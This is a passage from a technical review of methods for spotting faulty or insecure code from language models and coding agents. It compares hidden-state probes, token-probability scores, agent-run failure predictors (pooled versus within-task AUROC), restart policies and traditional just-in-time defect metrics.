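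*Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation* (Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden-state detectors with token probabilities for flagging faulty lines, using the same lines for both. The code came from older models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, which wrote Python functions and repaired Java bugs. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), on which random guessing scores about equal to the share of faulty lines. The table gives the average PR-AUC over four models and the AUROC for one of them, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

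| Line score | Average PR-AUC | AUROC, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.256 | 0.474 |
| Average log probability (perplexity) | 0.205 | 0.520 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.242 | 0.551 |
| Total log probability | 0.235 | 0.581 |
| Small neural network on hidden states | 0.638 | 0.836 |
| Transformer on hidden states | 0.654 | 0.844 |
| Transformer on hidden states, attention and token probabilities | 0.678 | 0.843 |

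The token scores were close to guessing, but the detectors that read hidden states were far better. Training doesn't explain the whole difference, because a transformer trained only on token probabilities averaged 0.255. Token probabilities can be useful for ranking whole programs, as the results for top-5 entropy showed, but here they gave almost no indication of which line was wrong. In one of the study's examples, a function that should find the largest products of numbers from two lists compares only numbers at the same position. The loop is ordinary Python, and it looks wrong only when compared with the task.

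Some of the hidden-state detectors' advantage may come from flaws in the labels. Andriushchenko and colleagues labelled a line as faulty if it differed from a reference solution, so a correct line could count as wrong because it called a variable `sum` instead of `num`. Compared with labels assigned by hand, these labels had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.75. Unlike a raw probability, a trained detector can learn such quirks. When the lines were instead labelled by GPT-5.2, which agreed much better with people, the full detector's PR-AUC for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B fell from 0.61 to 0.50. The detector was still clearly useful, since guessing scored 0.17 with the GPT-5.2 labels.

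The researchers also trained CodeBERT, a small model that reads only the code's text, as a line detector. It scored a PR-AUC between 0.34 and 0.54, worse than the hidden-state detectors but better than the token probabilities. A team using a closed coding agent could train a classifier like this on its own labels without access to the agent's internals.

The detectors again transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on Python-writing tasks had a PR-AUC of 0.31 on Java repairs, compared with 0.61 for one trained on repairs and 0.26 for guessing. The line scores were also poor at predicting whether a whole function was correct. When the researchers flagged every function with a line scoring above 0.5, they misclassified 82 of 205 functions. Calling every function correct would have misclassified 86.

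### Insecure code

Functional tests miss many security faults, so a security probe needs its own labels. Researchers often get these from pairs of functions from before and after a security fix. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained one probe for each of nine types of weakness, using only about 50 to 150 functions per type. The probes recognised vulnerable functions more accurately than the same models did when asked. Even when the prompt described the weakness and gave examples, the models did about as well as chance.

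The researchers also used the hidden states to change what the model wrote. Whenever a probe indicated a risk, the software shifted the hidden states towards those of secure functions. This improved the security rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 8.9% and its HumanEval score by 2.1%. The result suggests that the model's choice of code depends partly on the information the probe reads. But they sampled training and test functions at random within each type, so both sets may contain similar functions from the same project.

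In a stricter test, Wiryadi trained probes on Python functions with four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Wiryadi then tested them on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, from projects outside the training data. For 147 of these vulnerabilities, the fix had changed a single function. The probe gave the vulnerable version a higher risk score than the fixed one in 61% to 67% of these cases, depending on which of five models the hidden states came from, compared with 50% for guessing.

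These probes read the hidden states of an open-weight model reviewing code it had not written. The functions came from real projects rather than from a coding agent. The results therefore don't show whether a model's hidden states reveal that it is writing a vulnerability.

The reviewer's written verdicts, which mostly tied, were right about both versions in only 1% to 13% of pairs. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" allow a fairer comparison on the same functions:

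| Method | Vulnerable version ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 61–67% |
| Yes/no probability, no examples | 34–50% |
| Yes/no probability, with examples | 35–57% |
| Yes/no probability after written reasoning | 45–58% |

The probe was ahead for all five models, but its lead over the last method was statistically significant for only one. A team willing to pay for written reasoning might therefore gain little from a probe.

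Comparing a function with its own fix rules out topic and difficulty as explanations, because both versions do the same job. Length is harder to rule out, because security fixes often add a check, so the vulnerable version may tend to be shorter. Always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would be a useful baseline. Reviewers don't normally have the fixed version to compare with, and even with it, the probe ranked about a third of the pairs the wrong way round. In Wiryadi's preliminary runs, the probe did no better than chance on the types of weakness found mostly in C and C++.

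In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to prompts from CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security. In one prompt, replacing the comma after "otherwise" with a V made DeepSeek-Coder leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its destination folder. The researchers then trained probes on the generating model's hidden states at the last token of the altered prompt, just before it started writing code, to predict whether the code would be both functional and secure.

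The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each of the three models. Each probe covered altered versions of a single task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain this result. But the random split put almost identical prompts in the training and test sets, and the result doesn't show that a probe would work on a new task. The label combines function and security, so a low score may mean only that the code won't work.

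AUROC varied by type of weakness. It averaged 0.753 when secure code had to check or clean untrusted input, and 0.674 when security depended on a local choice such as an algorithm or a setting. It was 0.830 for command injection but only 0.588 for signature verification. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles a function's overall structure, including any checks, before it starts writing, but chooses a single setting only when it reaches that point in the code.

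The unsafe YAML parser in the archive-import task is a choice of the second type, so a probe on the prompt would probably predict it poorly. The researchers expect hidden states read during generation to reveal more about such choices, but they haven't tested this.

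## Predicting failure from a coding agent's run

Most of the results so far concern short programs that a model writes in one go. The change a coding agent submits depends on a whole run of reading, editing and testing. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 agent runs for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. The median run had 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens, but only two edits.

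A risk score for a run therefore has to account for a program that keeps changing and a lot of text that never reaches the submitted change. A warning early in the run could save most of the computation that a failed attempt would use, but there is little evidence to base it on. By the end, there is much more evidence, and a finished patch that a reviewer could read.

### Reading the state of the program during a run

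Silva and colleagues ran the same simple agent software with two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each model attempted each task up to ten times. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks in several programming languages. After every edit, they checked four properties of the program. They recorded the model's hidden states at every fifth token and trained a linear probe for each property, keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of the data split. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer.

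| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.571 | 0.779 | 0.587 | 0.737 |
| Passes all the benchmark's tests | 0.727 | 0.732 | 0.828 | 0.832 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.708 | 0.722 | 0.808 | 0.841 |
| Breaks a test that used to pass | 0.678 | 0.745 | 0.721 | 0.792 |

The probes were poor at predicting whether programs in SWE-bench Verified would parse, because more than 92% did, which left few failures to train on. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Probes for full correctness still had an AUROC of 0.645 to 0.781 when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other.

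Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict a property of the program several steps later. For Laguna's longer runs on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for full correctness fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps ahead. On SWE-bench Pro, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65. They conclude that the model's hidden states contain information about edits it will make up to roughly 25 steps later.

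Part of these results may have simpler explanations. The original code always fails some of the benchmark's tests, so a probe can beat chance at predicting correctness just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Each label also stays the same until the next edit, and with so few edits per run, the program 25 steps ahead may be the same as the current one. The probe may also be detecting how hard the task is. The AUROC on SWE-bench Pro was still about 0.60 at 50 steps ahead, and information about specific edits should fade over that distance, while information about difficulty would not. The study reports only AUROCs that compare runs across different tasks, so it can't separate these explanations.

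### Scoring a closed agent's text with a small open model

A team that uses a closed agent cannot probe its hidden states, but it can run a small open-weight model over the agent's text and compute the probability the small model assigns to each token. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) calls the small model a draft model. The term comes from a technique for speeding up generation in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, although here the small model checks the large model's tokens.

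Suppose the agent wrote a token to which the draft model gives a probability of 0.05, while its own first choice had 0.60. The method records three numbers for that position:

- The surprisal is −ln 0.05, or 3.00.
- The gap to the draft model's first choice is ln 0.60 − ln 0.05, or 2.48.
- The entropy describes the draft model's whole distribution.

The method summarises each of these numbers with eight statistics, such as the mean and maximum, over the agent's last three steps. It does this separately for the agent's reasoning and its commands, because commands have a rigid format and much lower entropy. Adding the two text lengths gives 50 features, which a logistic regression uses to predict whether the agent's next action will run without raising an exception.

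The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter draft model to score Qwen3-Coder-480B. On SWE-bench Verified, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.82 for a method that reads the agent's own log probabilities. The AUROC dropped to 0.71 when reasoning was not separated from commands, and to 0.61 when the draft model was not trained on the agent's text. A draft model trained on Qwen's text had an AUROC of 0.69 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model that is long out of date.

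Grotov and Malykh used the score to block actions that looked likely to fail and ask the agent to plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of actions that raised an error fell from 21% to 15%. On DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, it fell from 14% to 6%. The agent also used 14% to 19% fewer tokens per task. But the share of tasks it solved fell from 49% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified and from 64% to 63% on DA-Code.

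Some of the blocked actions would have worked, and replanning doesn't always lead to success. An exception also doesn't always mean something has gone wrong, since an agent may run a script to reproduce the bug it has to fix. The method reduces failed commands, but the experiments don't show that it can identify faulty patches.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

An agent can fail because the task is too hard for its model, or because one attempt went wrong on a task the model often solves. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) calls the second case a bad run. Most studies of failure prediction can't separate the two cases because they use pooled AUROC, which compares every failed run with every successful run in the dataset. Within-task AUROC compares failed and successful runs only if they are by the same model on the same task. A task with two successes and three failures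 therefore provides six pairs to compare, and a task where every attempt had the same outcome provides none.

The two measures can differ widely, as in the earlier example of an easy task that a model solves nine times out of ten and a hard one that it solves once. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found exactly this pattern in two real Django tasks. They write pooled AUROC as a weighted average:

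pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC,

where w is the share of failed-successful pairs that come from the same task. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs do, so w is 0.18. A score that contains only each task's failure rate ties on those 18, for a within-task AUROC of 0.50, and ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, for a cross-task AUROC of 0.988. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.90.

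As the number of tasks grows, w becomes tiny. It was about 0.0007 for Laguna's attempts at 500 tasks, so a monitor that perfectly distinguished bad runs from good ones within each task would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003 compared with one that guessed. A high pooled AUROC is therefore almost no evidence that a monitor can recognise a bad run.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed both measures for 80,036 runs by three older Llama-3 models. Their predictor used features such as message lengths, error messages and repeated actions from the first part of each run.

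| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate of the task only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Shi and Assunção found a similar gap for more recent models. They used 3,492 runs in which seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, attempted each SWE-bench Verified task once. Their difficulty score, the share of 16 other models that had failed the task, had a pooled AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the text of the run up to step 20 had an AUROC of about 0.62. They then added the text predictors to a score that already included task difficulty and the model's overall ability. In all 18 versions they tried, the change in AUROC was statistically equivalent to zero, within a preset margin of 0.02 either way.

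Because each model ran each task only once, any comparison within a task is between different models. In these comparisons, the text predictors had an AUROC of about 0.60, while predicting from the model's identity alone gave 0.72. The text predictors ranked about 68% of pairs correctly when the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded. They had apparently learned to recognise the weaker models from their text, even though they weren't given the models' names.

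The same problem affects simpler warning signs, such as the length of a run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful runs by the same agent, but shorter than successful runs by other agents on the same task. Agents that gathered context before editing and spent more of their steps on validation succeeded more often. But these habits varied mainly between agents, so they may indicate a better agent rather than a better run.

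### What early steps reveal about attempts at the same task

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested within-task prediction on 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and agent software. After 20,000 tokens, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four, no better than chance. In the main dataset, agents had by then run a test in 88% of the runs still in progress and edited code in a third, so in most runs they had done more than read files.

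Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to remove task difficulty from the training data. They trained a classifier only on differences between successful and failed attempts at the same task, and fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of such attempts. Both had a within-task AUROC of 0.50. The result was the same for tasks the agent usually solved and tasks it rarely solved.

There are many bad runs to find, but the early text doesn't seem to reveal them. Shi and Assunção examined repeated attempts by two Llama models at 522 tasks and found that differences between runs of the same model on the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, while task difficulty accounted for 53%.

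The signal improves later in a run. In the main dataset of *Continue or Restart?*, the within-task AUROC was 0.52 after 30,000 tokens, 0.54 after 40,000 and 0.56 after 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going. The paper also measured how much of the official fix's location each finished run's patch had edited. An agent can edit the right place and still get the fix wrong, and even this check, which requires knowing the official fix, had a within-task AUROC of only 0.62.

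These tests used only the text of the runs, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested hidden states. Using runs that Silva and colleagues had collected on SWE-bench Verified, they trained new probes to predict the final outcome from the hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6 and 0.513 for Laguna. One of the Qwen3.6 probes reached 0.551, a small but statistically significant result. For Laguna, the data ruled out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal.

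Probes could identify the repository from the hidden states almost perfectly, which may help them estimate a task's difficulty. A baseline that used only the number of turns and tokens so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four points, even though its within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

Outside coding, too, probes on hidden states may detect hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used probes to stop agents early in a crafting game and a simulated shop. In the best case, the method saved 60% of generated tokens while aiming to let 90% of successful runs finish. The study compares runs across tasks and doesn't report within-task figures, so much of the saving may come from giving up on hard tasks. In mathematical reasoning, *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reproduced a probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.849 and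 tested it on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. The probe did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same problem.

Failures by weaker models seem easier to predict. Among 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUROC of 0.832 for the weakest model, but only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. This is only an association, because the models differ in more than ability. Still, a monitor that works on a small model may not work on the stronger model a team uses.

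Testing a monitor at a fixed fraction of each run can also make it look better than it is. Nobody knows when a quarter of a run has passed until the run is over, so this gives the monitor information about the final length. One published method had a pooled AUROC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered a similar amount of the run.

### Stopping and restarting runs

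Predicting failure during a run could let a team stop a failing attempt and start again. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs with a policy that could stop a run after 20,000 tokens and replace it with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts shared a limit of 75,000 tokens, so the replacement had 55,000 left and had to explore the repository from scratch.

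In one combination of model and agent software, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of the tasks within the limit and used an average of 68,100 tokens. Restarting the half of the runs predicted least likely to succeed solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. In 216 of 224 restart settings, continuing did at least as well as restarting on both success rate and token use, and better on at least one. Seven settings were exact ties, and in the last, restarting raised the success rate by less than 0.01 percentage points but used more tokens.

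Restarting runs based on the predictions sometimes beat restarting the same number of runs at random, by up to 1.98 percentage points. Nearly all of this gain came from stopping more runs on hard tasks, where fewer runs would have succeeded anyway. Choosing between attempts at the same task contributed at most 0.24 points.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, report better results with a different design. Their monitor is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. It raises no alarm before step 20. During training, it also learned to predict how many of the failing tests the unfinished patch would fix. With the threshold set to wrongly stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four models.

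For Qwen3.6-27B, that threshold stopped 67 of 500 test runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 succeeded. The monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. Without restarts, losing the 16 successes would lower the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 63.4%.

The researchers then tried restarting the runs, using a looser threshold that stopped 194 of the 500. The new run began with a clean copy of the code and no memory of the first attempt, but it could inspect the earlier edits and choose whether to apply them. The published percentages work out to these counts:

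| Outcome | Restart with earlier edits available | Restart from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs repaired, out of 114 | 33 | 23 |
| Successful runs lost, out of 80 | 7 | 22 |
| Net change in solved runs | +26 | +1 |
| Extra tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

Restarting with the edits raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%. Keeping the edits therefore mattered much more than stopping the right runs, and it protected most of the 80 runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake.

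These results are compatible with the negative ones. Wang and colleagues gave each restarted run a fresh budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues made both attempts share one. Restarting from scratch barely helped in either study. Wang and colleagues trained their monitor partly on pairs of attempts at the same task but don't report its within-task AUROC, so some of the token savings may come from stopping runs on hard tasks.

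Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be for early stopping to help. They simulated monitors of different quality on Laguna's runs, with a fixed token budget shared across many tasks. Stopping runs after five turns helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with the larger budget and 0.93 with the smaller one. The early monitors they evaluated reached 0.50 to 0.55.

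### What remains untested

The within-task studies are strong evidence against using early text to decide which of several attempts to abandon, at least for capable models. They also show that a pooled AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9 can't justify such a decision. But they provide much less evidence about judging a finished patch, which is what a reviewer needs to do.

Srinivasan and colleagues explicitly exclude hidden-state monitors from their conclusions. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues study these monitors, but only for the first ten turns, when many agents have not yet written the code they will submit. On the same runs, features of the agent's behaviour had a within-task AUROC of 0.656 once the runs were complete, so some predictive information does appear later. None of these studies gives a within-task figure for hidden states read after the last edit.

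Silva and colleagues recorded hidden states throughout each run, and on SWE-bench Verified, 203 tasks for Laguna and 174 for Qwen3.6 had both successful and failed attempts. With this data, someone could train a probe on the hidden states at the end of each run and test it only between attempts at the same task. Until then, the AUROC of 0.83 for correctness is evidence that hidden states help to rank programs across tasks and stages of a run, but not that they can identify the faulty patch among several attempts at one task. Probes on single programs gave weak within-task results, which is a reason to expect a lower AUROC from this test.

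### Using task difficulty to direct review

A signal that reflects only task difficulty can still be useful to a reviewer. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, each for a different task, and gets 10% of the 50 hard tasks and 90% of the 50 easy ones right. On average, 45 of the hard changes and five of the easy ones are faulty, so a reviewer who reads only the hard changes will see 45 of the 50 faulty ones.

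Suppose the team restarts those 50 runs instead. The agent still has a 10% chance on each task, so the new runs produce five correct changes on average, the same number as before, and the team has paid for both sets of runs. Another run of the same agent has the same weaknesses and lacks the new information a reviewer would bring.

Pooled AUROC is therefore a reasonable measure when each change in the review queue comes from a different task. Within-task AUROC matters when a team must choose between several attempts at one task or decide whether to retry a particular run.

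Human attention may be especially valuable on tasks that are hard for agents but not for people. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, although each official fix changed at most ten lines in one file. Human annotators had estimated that each task would take less than an hour, and four less than 15 minutes. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it on a high-resolution screen. The official fix was three lines long, but it required knowing that the library stored the original resolution separately. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, so evidence that it had looked in the right place would have been little reassurance.

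The main practical problem is estimating the difficulty of a new task. The score with an AUROC of 0.92 required the results of 16 other models on the same task, which an ordinary project doesn't have. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used only the words of the task description and the repository name, and got a pooled AUROC of about 0.60. They cite a more elaborate model by Ge and colleagues that reached 0.79 from the task description alone and 0.84 with other task features.

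On SWE-bench Verified, the success rates of Laguna and Qwen3.6 on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so a team could also have a cheaper model attempt a task several times and use its failure rate as a warning. This requires tests that can distinguish success from failure, and if the project's tests are weak, the failure rate will be misleading.

All of these AUROCs include runs that failed in obvious ways, such as submitting no patch or breaking existing tests. A reviewer mostly sees changes that have already passed the project's tests. Difficulty may be less useful for ranking those, so a team should measure its usefulness on the changes that reach review.

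## The baseline of size, churn, complexity and history

The size of a change and the history of the files it touches are known as soon as someone submits the change. These measurements take almost no computation, so a model signal is worth collecting only if it improves on them.

### Why these measurements should track faults

The simplest predictor is the number of lines. If each line independently had a 1% chance of containing a fault, a 10-line change would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-line change would have a 63% chance.

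Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in the 1970s, counts decisions instead of lines. For a single function, it equals the number of decision points, such as `if` and `while`, plus one. Take this function:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    if weight <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = 12
    if express:
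        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

The function has three `if` statements, so its complexity is 4. Each decision adds a case that the programmer has to get right and a tester has to cover. If a parcel of exactly 10 kg should cost 12, the function needs `>=` instead of `>`, but this correction leaves the complexity at 4. Complexity can show that a function has many cases where a mistake is possible, but it can't show whether the code contains one.

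Churn measures how much code changes. Fifty new lines are probably a bigger change to a 100-line file than to a 5,000-line one, so researchers often divide the lines added by the size of the file. The result, called relative churn, is 0.5 for the small file and 0.01 for the large one.

Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, combined 14 measurements of this kind in 2013. Just-in-time defect prediction estimates, when someone submits a change, how likely it is to introduce a fault. Their metrics fall into five groups:

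| Group | Metrics | Why they should track faults |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Subsystems touched; directories touched; files touched; entropy of the edits across files | The author has to keep track of more places |
| Size | Lines added; lines deleted; lines in the touched files before the change | More code gives more chances for a mistake |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a fault | Files with past faults tend to have more later |
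| History | Developers who changed the files before; average time since the files last changed; number of distinct last changes to them | Earlier activity can point to code that is unstable or hard to understand |
| Experience | The author's past changes; the same count with recent changes weighted more; past changes to the same subsystems | Authors who know the code should make fewer mistakes |

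The entropy in the diffusion group uses the same formula as token entropy, but with files in place of tokens and logarithms to base 2. If a change modifies 30 lines in one file, 20 in another and 10 in a third, the entropy is 1.46. Dividing by the maximum for three files, log₂ 3, gives 0.92, which means the change is spread almost evenly. If 58 of the 60 lines were in one file, with one line in each of the others, the normalized value would be 0.15.

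Recent experience is the sum of an author's past changes, each divided by one plus its age in years. An author with three changes this year, four from a year ago and three from two years ago scores 3/1 + 4/2 + 3/3, or 6.

### How well they predict faults

Kamei and colleagues tested the metrics on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects, with labels mostly from SZZ. A logistic regression had an average accuracy of 68%, a recall of 64% and a precision of 34%. About 20% of the open-source changes were faulty, so calling all of those changes sound would have been about 80% accurate but found no faults.

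The open-source projects averaged 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were faulty. The model would flag 3.4 of the 9.4, including 1.3 faulty ones, so reviewers would read about two sound changes a day unnecessarily. Most of the faulty changes it missed touched few files or weren't bug fixes.

Changes that touched more files or had higher relative churn were generally riskier. Other metrics were linked to higher risk in some projects and lower risk in others. More author experience, for example, went with higher risk in two open-source projects and one commercial project, but with lower risk in three other open-source projects. Kamei and colleagues cite one possible explanation, that experienced developers take on the more complex parts of a system. A weight learned on one project may therefore have the wrong sign on another.

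Change history has generally predicted faults better than code complexity has. Kamei and colleagues cite two studies that compared them. In the one by Graves and colleagues, past changes and fixes predicted faults better than measures such as cyclomatic complexity. In the one by Moser and colleagues, they did at least as well on Eclipse, a Java development environment. A likely reason is that complexity describes the state of a file, which may barely differ between two changes made in the same week. It can show that a file is hard to change, but it gives little help in deciding which change to read.

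Later researchers trained neural networks on the changed code itself. *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared two of these networks, DeepJIT and CC2Vec, with a logistic regression that used only the number of lines added. On 310,370 commits from six projects, the one-feature model had an average AUROC of 0.725, while DeepJIT had 0.707 and CC2Vec 0.706. When trained on other projects, the networks fell to 0.681 and 0.677, but the one-feature model stayed at 0.725.

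The ranking stayed the same because a logistic regression on one feature only converts that feature into a probability. As long as more lines mean more risk, the regression ranks changes by lines added, whatever the training data. A team can therefore compute this baseline without labels, but needs labels to measure how well it works.

Zeng and colleagues also found that DeepJIT's published program replaced the contents of each changed file with a fixed label meaning "added code, removed code". The network's input therefore showed roughly how many files had changed, but not the code in them. This version had an AUROC of 0.771 on the two projects from the original study. When the researchers supplied the actual code, the AUROC dropped to 0.744.

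Size may predict faults well partly because of how the commits are labelled. SZZ labels a commit as faulty if it was the last to touch a line that a bug fix altered, and larger commits tend to be the last to touch more lines. Suppose each non-faulty line has a 0.1% chance of being altered in a bug fix. SZZ would then wrongly label about 1% of 10-line commits as faulty, but 63% of 1,000-line commits. This bias is inferred from how SZZ works, not measured, but it is a good reason to check a size baseline against hidden tests or manual labels too.

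More recent methods predict defects better than the number of added lines does. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) processed commits from 11 Apache projects in time order. Each prediction used only earlier information, and labels became available after a delay.

| Method | Information used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 12 change metrics | 0.716 |
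| DeepJIT | Commit message and changed code | 0.720 |
| One-feature model | Lines added | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 12 change metrics | 0.774 |
| JITLine | 12 change metrics and tokens from the changed code | 0.792 |
| KG-Commit | A graph of the project's history, code structure and commit messages | 0.809 |

A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can learn, for example, that a large change is risky only when it touches several files. The logistic regression on the same metrics did worse than the number of added lines alone, so using more metrics isn't enough without a suitable model.

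KG-Commit also uses information from outside the commit. In one example from the paper, a commit moves `Config.java` to another package without changing its contents, and the build fails because another file still imports it from the old location. Any measurement of the commit alone would make it look harmless. However, KG-Commit's AUROC advantage over JITLine was not statistically significant across the 11 projects (p = 0.067).

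*Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022) improved the traditional metrics without a neural network. It added measurements of the pull request, such as a commit's position within it, and of the code's syntax tree, such as the depth of newly added elements. On six projects, these measurements raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between predictions and labels, by 21% on average.

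### Whether models that read a change understand it

*ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on more reliable labels. Its dataset contains 3,164 faulty and 10,268 sound changes to single functions in 22 C and C++ projects. A change counted as faulty if a developer later reverted it and a model classified it as defective based on the messages and code. In a manual check of 100 changes labelled faulty, 92 of the labels were correct.

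The best model, a version of CodeBERT trained for this task, had an average F1 of 0.397. This is only slightly above the 0.38 that would come from flagging every change, since about 23.6% of the changes are faulty. CodeBERT's ranking of the changes was somewhat better than guessing, with a PR-AUC of about 0.33 compared with 0.24.

Nam and colleagues then distorted the changes to find out what information the models were using. Suppose a developer replaces `use(p);` with `if (p) use(p);` to prevent a crash when a pointer is null. Swapping the added and deleted lines turns the repair into a change that introduces the crash, so a model that based its prediction on what the code does should give a different answer.

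None of the distortions lowered the F1 of CodeBERT or Qwen2.5-7B by more than 0.013. CodeBERT's PR-AUC also stayed at about 0.33 when the labels for added and deleted lines were reversed, so the little information it had didn't depend on the direction of the change. It probably relied on which words appeared in the code.

These models are small or old, and the result doesn't carry over to the best current ones. But it does suggest testing any detector that reads changes by reversing some known bug fixes and checking whether their risk scores rise.

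### What agents do to each metric

The reasons for using these metrics assume that a person wrote the code. Few studies have directly measured how well they predict faults in agents' changes, so most of the effects below are inferences from how the metrics work.

**Size.** Agents often submit larger changes than people do, and some of the extra code is unnecessary. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined patches for SWE-bench Verified that agents had continued to edit after their own tests first passed. About 30% of the code in these patches was unneeded, and reverting to the first passing version reduced this only to 29%. In other groups of patches, 6% to 8% of the code was unneeded.

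*TRIM* (2026) likewise describes unnecessary changes building up as agents repeatedly edit and test. Unneeded code adds lines, which makes a change look riskier, but its only harm may be the time it takes to read. Faults per added line could therefore differ between agents and humans, so a team should probably fit the effect of size separately for agents' changes. Counting test code separately would also help, since agents write a larger share of their lines in test files than humans do.

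**Relative churn and file history.** Relative churn can't be calculated for a new file because there are no earlier lines to divide by. A new file also has no previous developers and no time since its last change. Software might fill these gaps with zeros, but a zero for the time since the last change would mean that the file had just been edited. Recent edits were associated with higher risk in the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, so a defect model that learned this pattern would accidentally raise its risk estimate for every new file. A separate marker for new files avoids this, and the history of the surrounding directory could stand in for the missing file history.

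An agent may also submit in a single commit what a person would have spread over a week of commits. The agent's commit then lacks the record of recent changes that the later commits in a human series have. Comparing whole pull requests is probably fairer than comparing commits, especially since some agents split their work into many commits and others don't.

**Diffusion.** Software can count the files and subsystems a change touches the same way for agents and people. The traditional explanation for the risk of widely spread changes is that people struggle to remember every place that needs to change. An agent can search the whole repository, which may weaken this effect, but it may also miss a dependency that its search terms don't match. Small, concentrated fixes, such as the one in Matplotlib, can also be hard for agents.

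Kamei and colleagues measured a change's **purpose**, meaning whether it fixes a bug, by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "bug". Agents write their own messages, often in a standard format, so a word may appear more or less often for reasons unrelated to the work. Rahman and colleagues had already found keyword rules unreliable. The agent's task is probably a better source for this metric than its commit message.

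The **experience** group loses most of its meaning when an agent writes the code. Suppose one agent account has made 3,000 changes to a project this year. Its recent experience is 3,000, compared with 6 for the human author in the example above. If the agent starts each run without memory of earlier ones, it has learned nothing about the project from those changes. If the provider replaces the model behind the account, the score carries over to a model that has never worked on the project.

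The count of past changes can also be wrong for people, because agents' commits are often recorded under a developer's name. A developer who has written 200 changes and submitted 800 from an agent may appear to have written all 1,000. Two possible replacements for the count are the reviewer's experience with the subsystem and the past fault rate of the particular model version on similar work, but both still need testing.

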